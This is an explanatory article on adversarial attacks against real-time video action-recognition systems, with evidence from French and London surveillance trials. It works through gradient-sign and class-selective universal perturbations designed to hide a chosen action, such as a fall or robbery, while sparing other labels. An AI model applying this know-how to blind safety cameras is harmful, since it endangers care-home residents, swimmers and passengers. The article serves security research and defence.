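# Adversarial Attacks on Real-Time Video Action Recognition and the Detection of Inconsistent Outputs

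## How a live video stream becomes a stream of action labels

Action recognition software labels a stretch of video with what people are doing, such as walking, falling or fighting. Surveillance centres and care homes use it on live camera feeds to alert staff to the few moments that need attention. An adversarial attack alters the video, the scene or the training data so that the software reports the wrong action or no action at all. Some attacks produce inconsistent outputs, which are labels that can conflict with the labels just before and after them, with the model's output on an altered copy of the same footage, or with other evidence about the scene. A detector is an automated check that flags video or outputs as probably manipulated. How well attacks and detectors work depends on how the system processes video between the camera and the operator.

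### From camera to clip

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes one system that turns live video into action labels. The camera sends compressed video over a network, and the software decodes it into frames, each a grid of pixels. A copy of every frame goes to each of five modules, which handle faces, licence plates, weapons, fire and smoke, and actions. The action module keeps recent frames in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new frame overwrites the oldest. After every 30 new frames, it samples frames from a two-second window and passes them to a neural network called SlowFast, which has one branch for appearance (8 frames) and one for motion (32 frames). The network uses a sequence of frames because a single image may not be enough to tell a hug from a fight.

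C3D, an older classifier, is simpler to follow number by number. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced it. C3D takes in one clip at a time, which is a fixed run of 16 consecutive frames. The software shrinks each frame to 128 by 171 pixels and crops it to 112 by 112. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one clip contains 602,112 numbers.

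C3D passes this block through eight convolution layers, which slide filters across it. Each filter spans 3 by 3 positions in the image and 3 in time, so its output reflects how a patch changes as well as how it looks. Tran and colleagues found that accuracy was clearly worse with filters that covered one frame at a time. Five pooling layers shrink the block by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and four of them also halve the time dimension, taking it from 16 to 1. Two layers of 4,096 values each then lead to a softmax layer, which gives every action a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. C3D processed 313 frames per second on a single graphics card of its day, about ten times the rate of an ordinary camera.

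A live stream has no natural boundaries between clips, so the usual solution is to divide it with a sliding window. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, a 2019 conference paper by Li, Neupane and colleagues that targets C3D, describes this method. The window selects the frames of one clip, then advances by a fixed number of frames, called the stride, and selects the next. With a window of 16 and a stride of 8, the clips are frames 1–16, 9–24, 17–32 and so on. Frame 20 then enters the classifier twice, as the 12th frame of one clip and the 4th frame of the next. With a stride of 4, it enters four times, at four different positions.

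| Stride (frames) | Clips that contain each frame | Sets of scores per second, at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 30 |

The counts exclude the first few frames of a stream. A shorter stride requires more computation, but it updates the labels more often and gives a detector several outputs to compare for the same moment. *Fast Real-Time Pipeline for Robust Arm Gesture Recognition* (2025) recommends keeping about half of the old frames at each step. It also bases the window length on the camera's frame rate. A 50-frame window covers 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second but 3.3 seconds at 15, where a gesture would span half as many frames as it did in training at 30.

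### From scores to an alert

Each clip yields one score per action, and each action's scores form a noisy curve over time. In tests on recorded video, developers can average the scores over the whole recording. When Tran and colleagues averaged ten clips per video on a set of sports videos, C3D's accuracy rose to 60.0%, from 44.9% for single clips. A live system cannot wait for the end of the video, so it has to smooth the scores over recent clips.

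The simplest method is a vote, in which the system reports the most common label among its last few outputs. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes a stricter rule with separate conditions for switching an alarm on and off. The alarm starts when at least N_on of the last W outputs are "robbery", and it stops only when that count falls to a smaller number, N_off, or lower. Suppose W is 30 and N_on is 20. Even if the classifier would have correctly labeled all 30 outputs "robbery", an attacker can prevent the alarm by changing 11 of them to another label in each window.

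Rules like these exist because raw outputs cause too many false alarms. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, the fire and smoke module raised an alarm on 13 of 25 harmless videos when any single frame could trigger one, and on 1 of 25 when a detection had to persist. The persistence requirement also made the module miss one of 24 real fires. The test was small and covered fire rather than actions, but persistence rules typically have these effects.

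Steadying a model's scores over time can delay its response to an action. *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (2026) tested one such method on surgical video with seven recognition models. The method reduced false alarms, summed over all classes, from 0.98 to 0.58 per second, but the average delay before the system registered an action grew from 6.4 to 9.3 seconds. Among labelled actions of at least 10 seconds, the share with no response in the first 30 seconds rose from 12.2% to 19.6%. A person's fall lasts a second or two, so a setting that suits surgery could miss it.

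The last step is to apply a threshold to the scores. Dumitru and Spînu's action module classifies behaviour as normal, fighting or vandalism, and raises an alert when fighting or vandalism scores above 0.5. It holds back repeat notifications for five seconds. The system also merges alarms that share a camera, an event type and a subject, so that one incident does not fill the operator's screen. The operator sees the newest frame with the most recent action label drawn over it. Because a new label arrives only about every two seconds, the label can describe something that has already ended. A brief mismatch between picture and label is therefore normal in this design, and a detector of inconsistent outputs has to allow for it.

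### Newer classifiers

Most current models replace or supplement C3D's local filters with a transformer, which cuts the clip into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, including patches far apart in the image or in time. Many of them first learn from unlabelled video by filling in hidden patches. Vision-language models are trained to relate images or video to text, so a user can describe the actions to look for in words. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a system built on CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. The system crops each person out of the frame, compares the crop with four sentences such as "A person falling down", and takes the best match as the score. It then smooths the scores over neighbouring frames and applies a threshold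 of 0.7. Because the system gives CLIP one image at a time, it does not measure motion directly, unlike C3D. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 video classifiers, from C3D to recent transformers and vision-language models, in one test framework. The most accurate there, UniFormerV2, labelled about 87% of unaltered videos correctly on a task with 400 actions. The software around all these models follows much the same steps. It decodes the video, samples frames, computes scores and combines them.

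### How a small change alters the label

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees the original content. If x is the clip as a list of numbers and p is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds, then the model receives x + p. To keep p hard to see, the attacker usually sets a limit ε and changes no number by more than ε.

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true label a low score. A common choice is J = −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the score of the true label y. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation p, within the limit, that makes −log Q(x + p) as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for one particular wrong label.

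Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input increases. The method uses only the sign of each rate to decide whether to raise or lower that number, and changes every number by the full ε.

A toy fall detector takes four pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 3, −2), adds the products and subtracts 0.9, which gives z = 0.4. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns this into a score of 0.60 for "fall". That is the correct label, and the loss is 0.51. The gradient of the loss is (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, 0.80). With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and the altered input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Now z = −0.4, the loss rises to 0.91, and the score for "fall" drops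 to 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.5 needed to sound the alarm.

A change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be visible, but real inputs need a much smaller change because they contain many more values. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts z by ε × m × n. If such a classifier had C3D's 602,112 inputs and an average weight size of only 0.001, moving every value by 1/255, the smallest change in an ordinary digital image, would shift z by about 2.4, three times the shift in the toy example. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, since it pushes z up about as often as down.

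C3D is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work. Their tests on handwritten digits support this. A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%, and a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They used a large ε of 0.25. People can still read black-and-white digits altered this much, but they would notice the change at once on video. Later attacks repeat the step many times with a smaller limit. Plinskiy and colleagues use 20 repetitions and a limit of 8/255 when the attacker can compute gradients directly.

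### Access, measures and test data

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it. A black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker can also build a substitute model, compute an adversarial example on it and try that example on the real target. If the example also fools the target, the attack transfers. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and NIST runs them to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

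The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified videos that the model misclassifies after the attack. If a model labels 80 of 100 videos correctly and an attack changes 60 of those 80 to wrong labels, the rate is 60/80, or 75%.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmanipulated inputs it flags. A rate that looks low can be unworkable on live video. At 30 frames per second and a stride of 8, one camera produces 324,000 clips a day, so a false positive rate of 1% per clip means 3,240 false flags a day. Many papers instead report AUC, which summarizes performance across all detection thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unmanipulated one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A good AUC does not guarantee good detection at the very low false positive rates that a live system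 needs.

Four datasets recur in this research, and *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li et al., 2020) describes three of them.

- UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 actions, about six seconds long on average.
- Jester has short recordings of 27 hand gestures, such as sliding a hand left or right, performed by crowd workers.
- Kinetics-400 has roughly 260,000 training and validation videos of 400 actions, trimmed to ten seconds.
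- Something-Something V2 has 220,847 videos of 174 basic actions with everyday objects, such as dropping something or picking it up.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a single frame is often enough to identify the action in UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. For example, a cricket pitch suggests cricket. In Something-Something V2, the first frames of dropping something and picking something up can look alike, so the model has to use motion. A result on one kind of dataset may not hold on the other.

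### What live video adds to the attacker's problem

An attacker who has a complete recording can split it into the same clips the classifier will use and run gradient steps for as long as necessary. Li and colleagues explain why this fails on a live stream.

The attacker cannot compute a perturbation for specific footage beforehand, because they do not know what the camera will show. Someone who wants to hide a fall in a care home, for example, does not know when it will happen.

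Computing an adversarial perturbation during the stream takes too long. Li and colleagues estimate the computation required as the frame rate times the number of gradient steps times the computation per step. At 30 frames per second and 20 steps, that is 600 gradient computations per second of video. Hardware has improved since 2019, but models have also grown. When Plinskiy and colleagues ran attacks on a high-end graphics card, the average processing time ranged from 2.3 to 35.7 seconds per video, depending on the model. By comparison, a C3D system with a stride of 8 starts a new clip about every quarter of a second.

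Even a white-box attacker who knows the window length and stride also does not know which frame the system started on, and so cannot tell where each clip begins. A perturbation designed for 16 frames in a certain order works less well when it spans two clips. Keeping track of the clip boundaries is even harder in Dumitru and Spînu's system, because its input queues drop frames under heavy load. Delaying the stream slightly would let an attacker see the action before choosing a perturbation, but Li and colleagues note that the attacker still wouldn't know the clip boundaries and would need just as much computation.

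Attackers get around the time limit by computing a universal perturbation in advance. This is a single p, computed from training videos, that works on videos the attacker has not seen. Adding it to incoming frames takes almost no computation. To succeed on a live stream, it also has to work wherever the clips begin.

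## Where live action recognition is used and what its errors lead to

An attacker's gain from changing a label depends on who receives it and what they do next. Two public trials, one in France and one at a London Underground station, produced detailed records of the events the software was meant to detect, how often it was wrong and how often anyone acted on its output. Much of the software in both trials located people and objects rather than classifying actions, and this affects which attacks could work against it.

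### France's trial under the Olympics law

In May 2023 France passed a law for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games that let police, fire services and transport operators run detection software on live security-camera video, in an experiment due to end on 31 March 2025. They could use the software only around sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on the public transport that served those events. The software could not use facial recognition. It could only alert an operator to eight kinds of event, and no decision about a person could be based on an alert alone.

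An official committee of members of parliament, independent experts and users of the software evaluated the trial. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), covers 33 events in 2024, at about 70 sites with about 800 cameras. Four organizations took part. The Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP and the national railway SNCF used software from Wintics, and the town of Cannes used software from Videtics.

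Before each event, staff drew detection zones on each camera's image and set thresholds. A density alert, for example, might require more than 10 people in the zone, at more than 5 per square metre. Each alert showed the operator the type of event detected, the camera and the time, but not which part of the picture had triggered it. The suppliers had trained the models on short video extracts, and the models did not continue learning during the trial.

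| Event | What the software has to establish | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | A person or vehicle is inside a drawn zone | Satisfactory |
| Movement in the wrong direction | The direction of travel | Satisfactory |
| Excessive crowd density | The number of people per square metre | Satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | A sudden gathering or scattering | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
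| Abandoned object | An object has no owner nearby | Uneven |
| Weapon | A firearm is in the picture | Uneven, tested only in Cannes |
| Fire | Flames or smoke are in the picture | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | A person is on the ground and did not choose to be | Very unsatisfactory |

Even the satisfactory categories had typical errors. When the head and torso of someone standing on a platform overlapped the track behind them in the flat camera image, the software reported a person on the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site with a large closed area across the river, moving branches, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts. Density counts became less reliable when people stood very close together or very near the camera.

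The crowd-movement results provide little evidence about accuracy. RATP set the required speed so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. SNCF also received none then, and reported only two detections from its tests. The few reports suggest that a group walking in the same direction at an ordinary pace could trigger the software.

SNCF counted 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were false, including 94 caused by station furniture and 35 by reflections, puddles or light. Another 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment and similar items that nobody needed to check, and the remaining 21 were useful.

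In Cannes, the weapon detector raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers wore close to the body. After the town chose lower cameras and better settings, the detector improved and picked up soldiers' rifles, but bag straps and pushchairs still caused errors. Car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset triggered the fire detectors. The fall detectors could not reliably distinguish people who had fallen from people who had sat or lain down on purpose, and in Cannes the software labelled the pavement as a person on the ground.

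The operators' counts follow the same pattern.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Forbidden area | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
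| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The last column gives the share of alerts that were wrong. The false positive rate would be far smaller, because it divides the false alerts by all the uneventful video the system processed. The counts also omit events the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation lists this as one of the difficulties of measuring performance, since a missed event leaves no record unless someone notices it another way.

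Few of the correct alerts led to action. RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 of them to its command post. The Paris police reported one intervention, at Vaires-sur-Marne, that they would not have made without the software, and SNCF reported four during the two Games. One reason is that the Games had exceptional numbers of police and staff, who could see most incidents themselves.

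The trial has since become longer and broader. It expired in March 2025, and an amendment to a transport security law would have prolonged it. The Constitutional Council struck out the amendment in April 2025 because it had no link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, noted in a submission to the Council. A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics restarted the trial until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

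A broad security law known as RIPOST changed the terms again in the summer of 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that its article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and allows it around public buildings and places at particular risk, whether or not an event is taking place. Each authorization can last up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. In September 2026 the government had not yet published the list of places. Continuous use would give operators more time to adjust the settings, which the evaluation found important, but it would also let an attacker study a fixed camera with a stable configuration.

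### London's trial at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested similar software at Willesden Green, a station in outer London with few staff, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, a computer at the station analysed video from existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. It sent alerts with still images to a dashboard that supervisors could open on a desktop computer or tablet.

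The project team began with 77 possible uses and chose 11, including unauthorized access, people on the track, people on the floor, unattended items and fare evasion. Most of these had several triggers, each with its own time limit. The system raised an alert when someone stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds or sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes, because past suicide attempts on the network had followed such patterns.

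The system generated over 44,000 alerts. It closed 25,000 automatically and sent over 19,000 to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Fare evasion accounted for over 26,000, and TfL had agreed with the unions not to alert station staff to it, because a confrontation could turn violent. Unauthorized access produced about 7,000 alerts, people over the yellow line 2,194, long stays on a bench 1,953, and people leaning over the platform edge 39. These counts include staged tests, so they do not show how often real incidents happened. The weapon detector's six alerts probably all came from tests in which a police officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station, since the station had no reported weapon incidents.

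The team wanted to detect aggression but could not, partly because of the training data a model would need. It used raised arms as a stand-in, since people often raise their arms in a fight. Staff could also use the gesture to call for help if they felt threatened and could not reach their radio. The system could therefore give the same label to an attacker, a victim or someone waving to a friend. A person can also shove or kick someone with their arms down, so evading the trigger takes no knowledge of neural networks.

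The team switched off bicycle and e-scooter detection early, after 644 alerts, many of them false. The software could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter and had a similar problem with types of bicycle. TfL also disabled the litter detector, although it was accurate, because it produced so many alerts about newspapers and paper cups that staff became frustrated.

### How much of this is action recognition

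Object detection locates people and things in a single image. Many of the alerts in both trials need little more than this. A forbidden-area alert checks whether a detected person is inside a drawn zone, a bench alert adds a timer, and a wrong-direction alert adds tracking from frame to frame. The Comité d'évaluation states that the software selected in France performs no behavioural analysis.

Of the eight French categories, crowd movement and falls depend most on what people do over time, and they gave the least usable results. In London the nearest equivalent was fare evasion, which covered jumping over a gate, crawling under it and following another passenger through. TfL considered these detections highly accurate, but the system also flagged parents who went through with small children. The team fixed that by excluding tailgaters shorter than the gate.

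A successful attack on a clip classifier such as C3D changes a score for a whole stretch of video. To defeat an intrusion alarm, an attacker must make the detector miss a person, or report them in the wrong place, for as long as they are in the zone. An attack success rate measured on a clip classifier therefore applies most directly to software that recognizes falls, fights or gestures.

Some shops use such software. The French company Veesion sells a system that looks for suspicious gestures in supermarkets. France's data protection authority found that the system did not comply with data protection law, and in June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, rejected the company's urgent challenge. La Quadrature du Net says that shops continue to install such software widely. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les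 commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), a bill that passed its first reading in February 2026, would permit a trial of automatic video analysis against theft until the end of 2027. An attempt to add the same measure to the RIPOST law failed.

Care homes use cameras to detect falls, the task on which the French systems did worst. That result may not apply to a bedroom, where the space is enclosed and the camera is close to the resident. The French trial found that software worked better under both conditions. Software could still mistake other movements for a fall, since a resident may kneel to pick something up or sit on the floor to dress. At Willesden Green, the software found several passengers who had fallen and needed help, but the same trigger also went off for people sitting on the platform edge and people sleeping rough at the entrances.

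Swimming pools use cameras to alert lifeguards to possible drownings. These systems generally look for a body that stays still under water, so they track a person's position over several seconds rather than recognize a characteristic movement. Reflections, which caused false alerts in French stations, are a constant problem at a pool. Pedestrian monitoring software also tends to rely on position and time, as the yellow-line trigger did, because intentions are not visible in the image.

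Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one out of four cases, more recent models could not identify basic details in unaltered video, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. These models analyse recordings, while a live system has the harder job of answering before it sees what happens next. But body cameras shake and turn with the officer, while most surveillance cameras are fixed. The finding is therefore only a rough guide to the error rate of live systems, but it makes it hard to assume that an attacker caused any single wrong label.

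### A missed event

The errors in the two trials came from weather, furniture, camera positions and settings. An attacker who can cause errors on purpose can also choose when and where they happen.

If the software misses an event, the guard, nurse or lifeguard who should act gets no alert. Someone may notice the event on another screen or in person, but this is less likely when there are more cameras. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, most of them on trains, and only a few dozen video operators.

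The software is also most useful where few people are around to notice its failures. During the Olympics, SNCF used it in stations where staff could not cover every area and left it out of the stations near the Stade de France, which had plenty of staff and police. The Paris police found it useful at Vaires-sur-Marne because no patrol was permanently stationed in the closed area. An attack that hides an intrusion there removes most of the protection, but might make no difference outside a crowded stadium.

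An attacker may only need to delay the alert, so a perturbation that works on most clips but not all can still succeed if the delay is long enough. SNCF did not use the software in stations where no one could intervene quickly, reasoning that a correct alert about someone crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest guard is several minutes away. In a pool, a few minutes without oxygen can cause brain damage or death. A fall in a care home usually allows more time, but a resident who cannot get up may lie on the floor until the next round, at risk of dehydration and pressure sores.

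Misses are also hard to discover afterwards. The TfL team watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed and used those examples to improve the models. The number of fare evasion alerts then rose sharply, so the earlier counts had probably left out a large share of the incidents, which nobody would have learned from the dashboard.

Technical faults at Willesden Green had the same effect as an attack that hides events. When a graphics processor failed, some alerts stopped appearing, and the team took a few days to notice. In another case, a device sent about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of 330,000, which overloaded the computer's memory and stopped it from processing any frames. The team then set up reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames per second the system processed. These reports can catch an outage, but they would not catch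 an adversarial perturbation, because the altered frames arrive at the normal rate and the software processes them normally.

### An invented event

A false alert can send someone to deal with an event that did not happen. In the French trial, a video operator checked the picture before deciding whether to send anyone. Only one alert in Cannes led municipal police officers to check on the ground. It concerned a blunt ornamental sword that someone had won at a fairground stall, and the matter ended there.

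In October 2025, the gun detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was outside the building after football practice with a crumpled bag of Doritos. The system, made by Omnilert, detects objects rather than actions, and no one had manipulated the video. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, who had not realized that the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him, but found no weapon.

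The human reviewers correctly rejected the alert, but the cancellation did not stop the response. This matters for attacks with hidden perturbations, because a reviewer will see an ordinary scene and should reject the alert. The rejection protects people only if everyone who received the alert learns of it before acting. Whoever is in front of the camera can be harmed within minutes. An attacker who could choose the moment could direct an armed response at a particular person.

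False alarms can also draw staff away from other areas or disrupt a site. An abandoned bag that staff consider suspicious may require bomb disposal officers and delay thousands of spectators, which is why French planners ranked such objects among the most serious risks to the Games.

Under some alarm rules, inventing an event takes more work than hiding one. With the robbery rule described earlier, an attacker can hide a robbery by changing 11 of the 30 outputs in each window, but inventing one in ordinary footage requires changing 20, all to the same wrong label. A system that raises an alarm on a single output does not have this difference.

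### A flood of alerts

An attacker can overwhelm the operators who check alerts by triggering enough false ones, but this can also happen without an attack. During the 2024 Cannes film festival, the software produced 37,194 alerts. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to intervene on the ground. They did not check the other 11,555, so they would have missed any real incident among those alerts.

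Over time, too many alerts can lead staff to change the settings. After the festival, Cannes raised its alert thresholds, which made the work manageable. Night supervisors at Willesden Green asked the project team to turn off every alert outside operating hours except the one for people on the track. These decisions were reasonable, but an attacker could exploit the same response by triggering false alerts of one type for weeks. Staff may then raise the threshold or switch the detector off, leaving a lasting gap in which the attacker can act without a perturbation. This may not take many alerts, since the 644 bicycle and scooter alerts before the switch-off in London amount to only a few a day.

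Limiting repeated alerts reduces the number of false ones but can also block real ones. RATP had its supplier set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same camera zone. That caps alerts of one type from one zone at 120 an hour, or 2,880 a day, which is still about fifty times as many as the supervisors at Willesden Green received from the whole station. A false alert also blocks any real alert of the same type from that zone for the next 30 seconds. Operators who open the camera's picture straight away may still see the real event, but those who have learned to dismiss that camera's alerts may miss it.

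The same arithmetic limits any detector of manipulated video. SNCF's system, with up to 300 cameras, produced about 12 false alerts a day for forbidden areas and abandoned objects. A manipulation detector with the 1% false positive rate considered earlier would add thousands of false alerts a day from a single camera. Operators would probably treat it as Cannes treated its first settings.

### One action reported as another

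In the last kind of error, the software detects an event but mislabels it. Staff may then respond with the wrong equipment or urgency, or the alert may go to the wrong place. This happened without an attacker in the French trial, where the software sometimes labelled people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. If one of them were ill, staff would be told to check a suspicious bag when the person needed medical help. An operator who looks at the picture can correct the mistake, but a correct label might have put the alert higher in the queue.

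In some systems the label also decides whether anyone receives an alert. At Willesden Green, a wheelchair triggered a live alert so that staff could help the passenger with the stairs, while a pram was only counted in the statistics. If the system had labelled a wheelchair as a pram, it would have recorded it without alerting staff. An attacker can look for other pairs of labels that are close in meaning but where only one triggers an alert.

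The scoring rule can also prevent an alert when the model splits its score between two alarming labels. Dumitru and Spînu's system, for example, raises an alert only when fighting or vandalism scores above 0.5. If the scores add up to 1 and a perturbation changes a fight's scores to 0.45 for fighting, 0.45 for vandalism and 0.10 for normal, the system raises no alert, even though the two behaviours it is meant to report have a combined score of 0.90. Adding the two scores before applying the threshold would trigger an alert in this case, but staff would still not know which behaviour to expect.

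A wrong label can also affect everyone in view. During a marathon in Cannes, the wrong-direction detector worked in reverse, and the supplier could not fix it before the race ended. Operators can recognize a fault like that quickly because the alerts contradict what they see hundreds of runners doing. They would not see such an obvious contradiction if an attack changed only the label of one rare action.

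## Noise patterns that hide one action in a live stream

To hide a fall or a robbery from live software, an attacker needs a perturbation that is ready before the action happens and works wherever the clips begin. It should also leave the labels of other actions unchanged, or staff may notice that something is wrong. Li and colleagues built and tested such a perturbation for C3D.

The threat model is a white-box attacker who can alter the video before it reaches the classifier, for example with malware. A perturbation leaves the real scene on the screen, whereas replaying old footage could reveal the attack. The attacker doesn't know when a resident will fall, so they would have to replace the video from every camera for long periods, and staff could notice the wrong weather or a person who appears in two places at once.

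### A generator trained against a fixed classifier

The researchers trained a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. The generator expands 100 random numbers through five layers into a block the size of one C3D clip. The last layer limits every value to between −1 and 1. Multiplying by 10 then gives changes of at most 10 steps on the 0–255 scale of a digital image.

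The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations, another tries to distinguish them from real data, and both learn. Here only the generator learns, while C3D stays fixed. At each training step, the software adds the generator's output p to a batch of training clips, runs C3D on the results and reads Q, the score of each clip's true label. It then adjusts the generator's weights to lower this loss, summed over the clips:

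−log(1 − Q(x + p))

The loss is 2.30 when the true label scores 0.9 and 0.11 when its score drops to 0.1. The same p has to lower the total loss over thousands of clips, so it cannot depend on the details of any one clip. Such a pattern is called a universal perturbation. During the attack, the software adds the first frame of p to one video frame, the second to the next, and so on, starting again after the sixteenth.

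Li and colleagues tested this plain version on UCF-101, with "applying lipstick" as the action to hide. C3D mislabelled 84.01% of the lipstick clips, but only 45.2% of the clips showing the other 100 actions kept their correct label. C3D labelled archery as "swing", a crawling baby as "cutting in kitchen" and biking as "golf swing". Errors like these could expose the attack, or set off the alarm the attacker wants to avoid if the software labels an ordinary customer as a shoplifter.

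### Sparing the other actions

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that with still images too, an observer may become suspicious when a perturbation disturbs every class. With separate images, an attacker can alter only the ones that matter. On a live stream, the attacker cannot pick out the right frames in advance, so the perturbation has to run all the time and affect only the target action.

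Li and colleagues call their solution a "dual-purpose" perturbation. It is a class-selective perturbation, and the generator learns it from a loss with two terms:

λ × Σ −log(1 − Q(x + p)) over target clips + Σ −log Q(x + p) over all other clips

The first term falls when the score for the target action's correct label drops, and the second falls when the scores for the other actions' correct labels are preserved. λ weights the first term.

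Suppose training could reach either of two perturbations. The first lowers the correct score to 0.1 on target clips and 0.5 on other clips. The second results in scores of 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. With one clip of each kind and λ = 1, the losses are 0.80 and 0.62, so training leads to the second perturbation. It keeps scores high on other clips but may fail to hide the target action, since 0.4 can still be the highest of 101 scores. With λ = 3, the losses are 1.01 and 1.64, so training leads to the first. An attacker who cares most about going unnoticed would therefore choose a small λ.

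Lipstick clips make up only about 1% of UCF-101, so the second term could easily outweigh the first. To balance the training data, the researchers used a tenth of the other clips and filled half of every batch with lipstick clips. They then kept λ at 1 for most experiments.

The class-selective perturbation hid 84.49% of the lipstick clips and left 88.03% of the other clips correctly labelled. Preserving the labels of other actions did not make it less effective at hiding the lipstick clips.

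Similarly selective attacks also work on models other than C3D. *CD-UAP* (2020) demonstrated them with still images on three standard datasets. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes perturbations that make recent medical models misclassify one type of tissue, with little effect on other types.

The loss lowers the correct label's score but does not control which label replaces it. In one example, "apply lipstick" became "apply eye makeup", which would not look strange to someone watching the labels. The survey also describes an image attack that makes a model give one chosen class a chosen wrong label. An attacker who could do this with video could make the system report a fall as someone sitting down.

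### What is left for a monitor to see

Consider a stream of 1,000 clips, of which 10 show the target action. Applying the UCF-101 rates gives these approximate counts:

| Perturbation | Target clips mislabelled, of 10 | Other clips mislabelled, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 1 | 81 |
| Class-selective | 8 | 119 |
| Plain | 8 | 543 |

Anyone comparing the labels with the video would soon notice the plain perturbation, because more than half the labels are wrong. The class-selective perturbation adds 38 errors to the 81 that C3D already makes. It still causes more than four new errors for every target clip it hides, because non-target clips are much more common.

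The number of errors without an attack is uncertain because two versions of the same paper report different accuracies for C3D on unaltered clips. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018), the earlier version, gives 96.1%, or 39 errors among the 990 clips, in which case the class-selective perturbation would triple the errors. The 2019 conference version gives 91.8%, or the 81 errors shown in the table, in which case errors would rise by about half. The later figure is more likely to be right, since the conference version also uses it as the baseline for its results on the other actions.

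An auditor who labelled 990 unrelated clips by hand could probably detect the attack. With a normal error rate of 8.2%, chance would rarely change the number of errors by more than about 17, and the perturbation changes it by 38. But a live system has no correct labels to compare its outputs against, and its operators often see only the outputs that trigger an alert.

The extra errors could still reach the operators. For the camera with 324,000 clips a day described earlier, an increase of 3.8 percentage points would mean about 12,000 more wrong labels. If only 1% of those triggered an alert, the camera would raise 120 extra alerts a day, more than twice as many as supervisors received from all of Willesden Green station. If none did, they would notice nothing. A fixed camera in a corridor records a much narrower range of actions than UCF-101 contains, so its error rate could be quite different.

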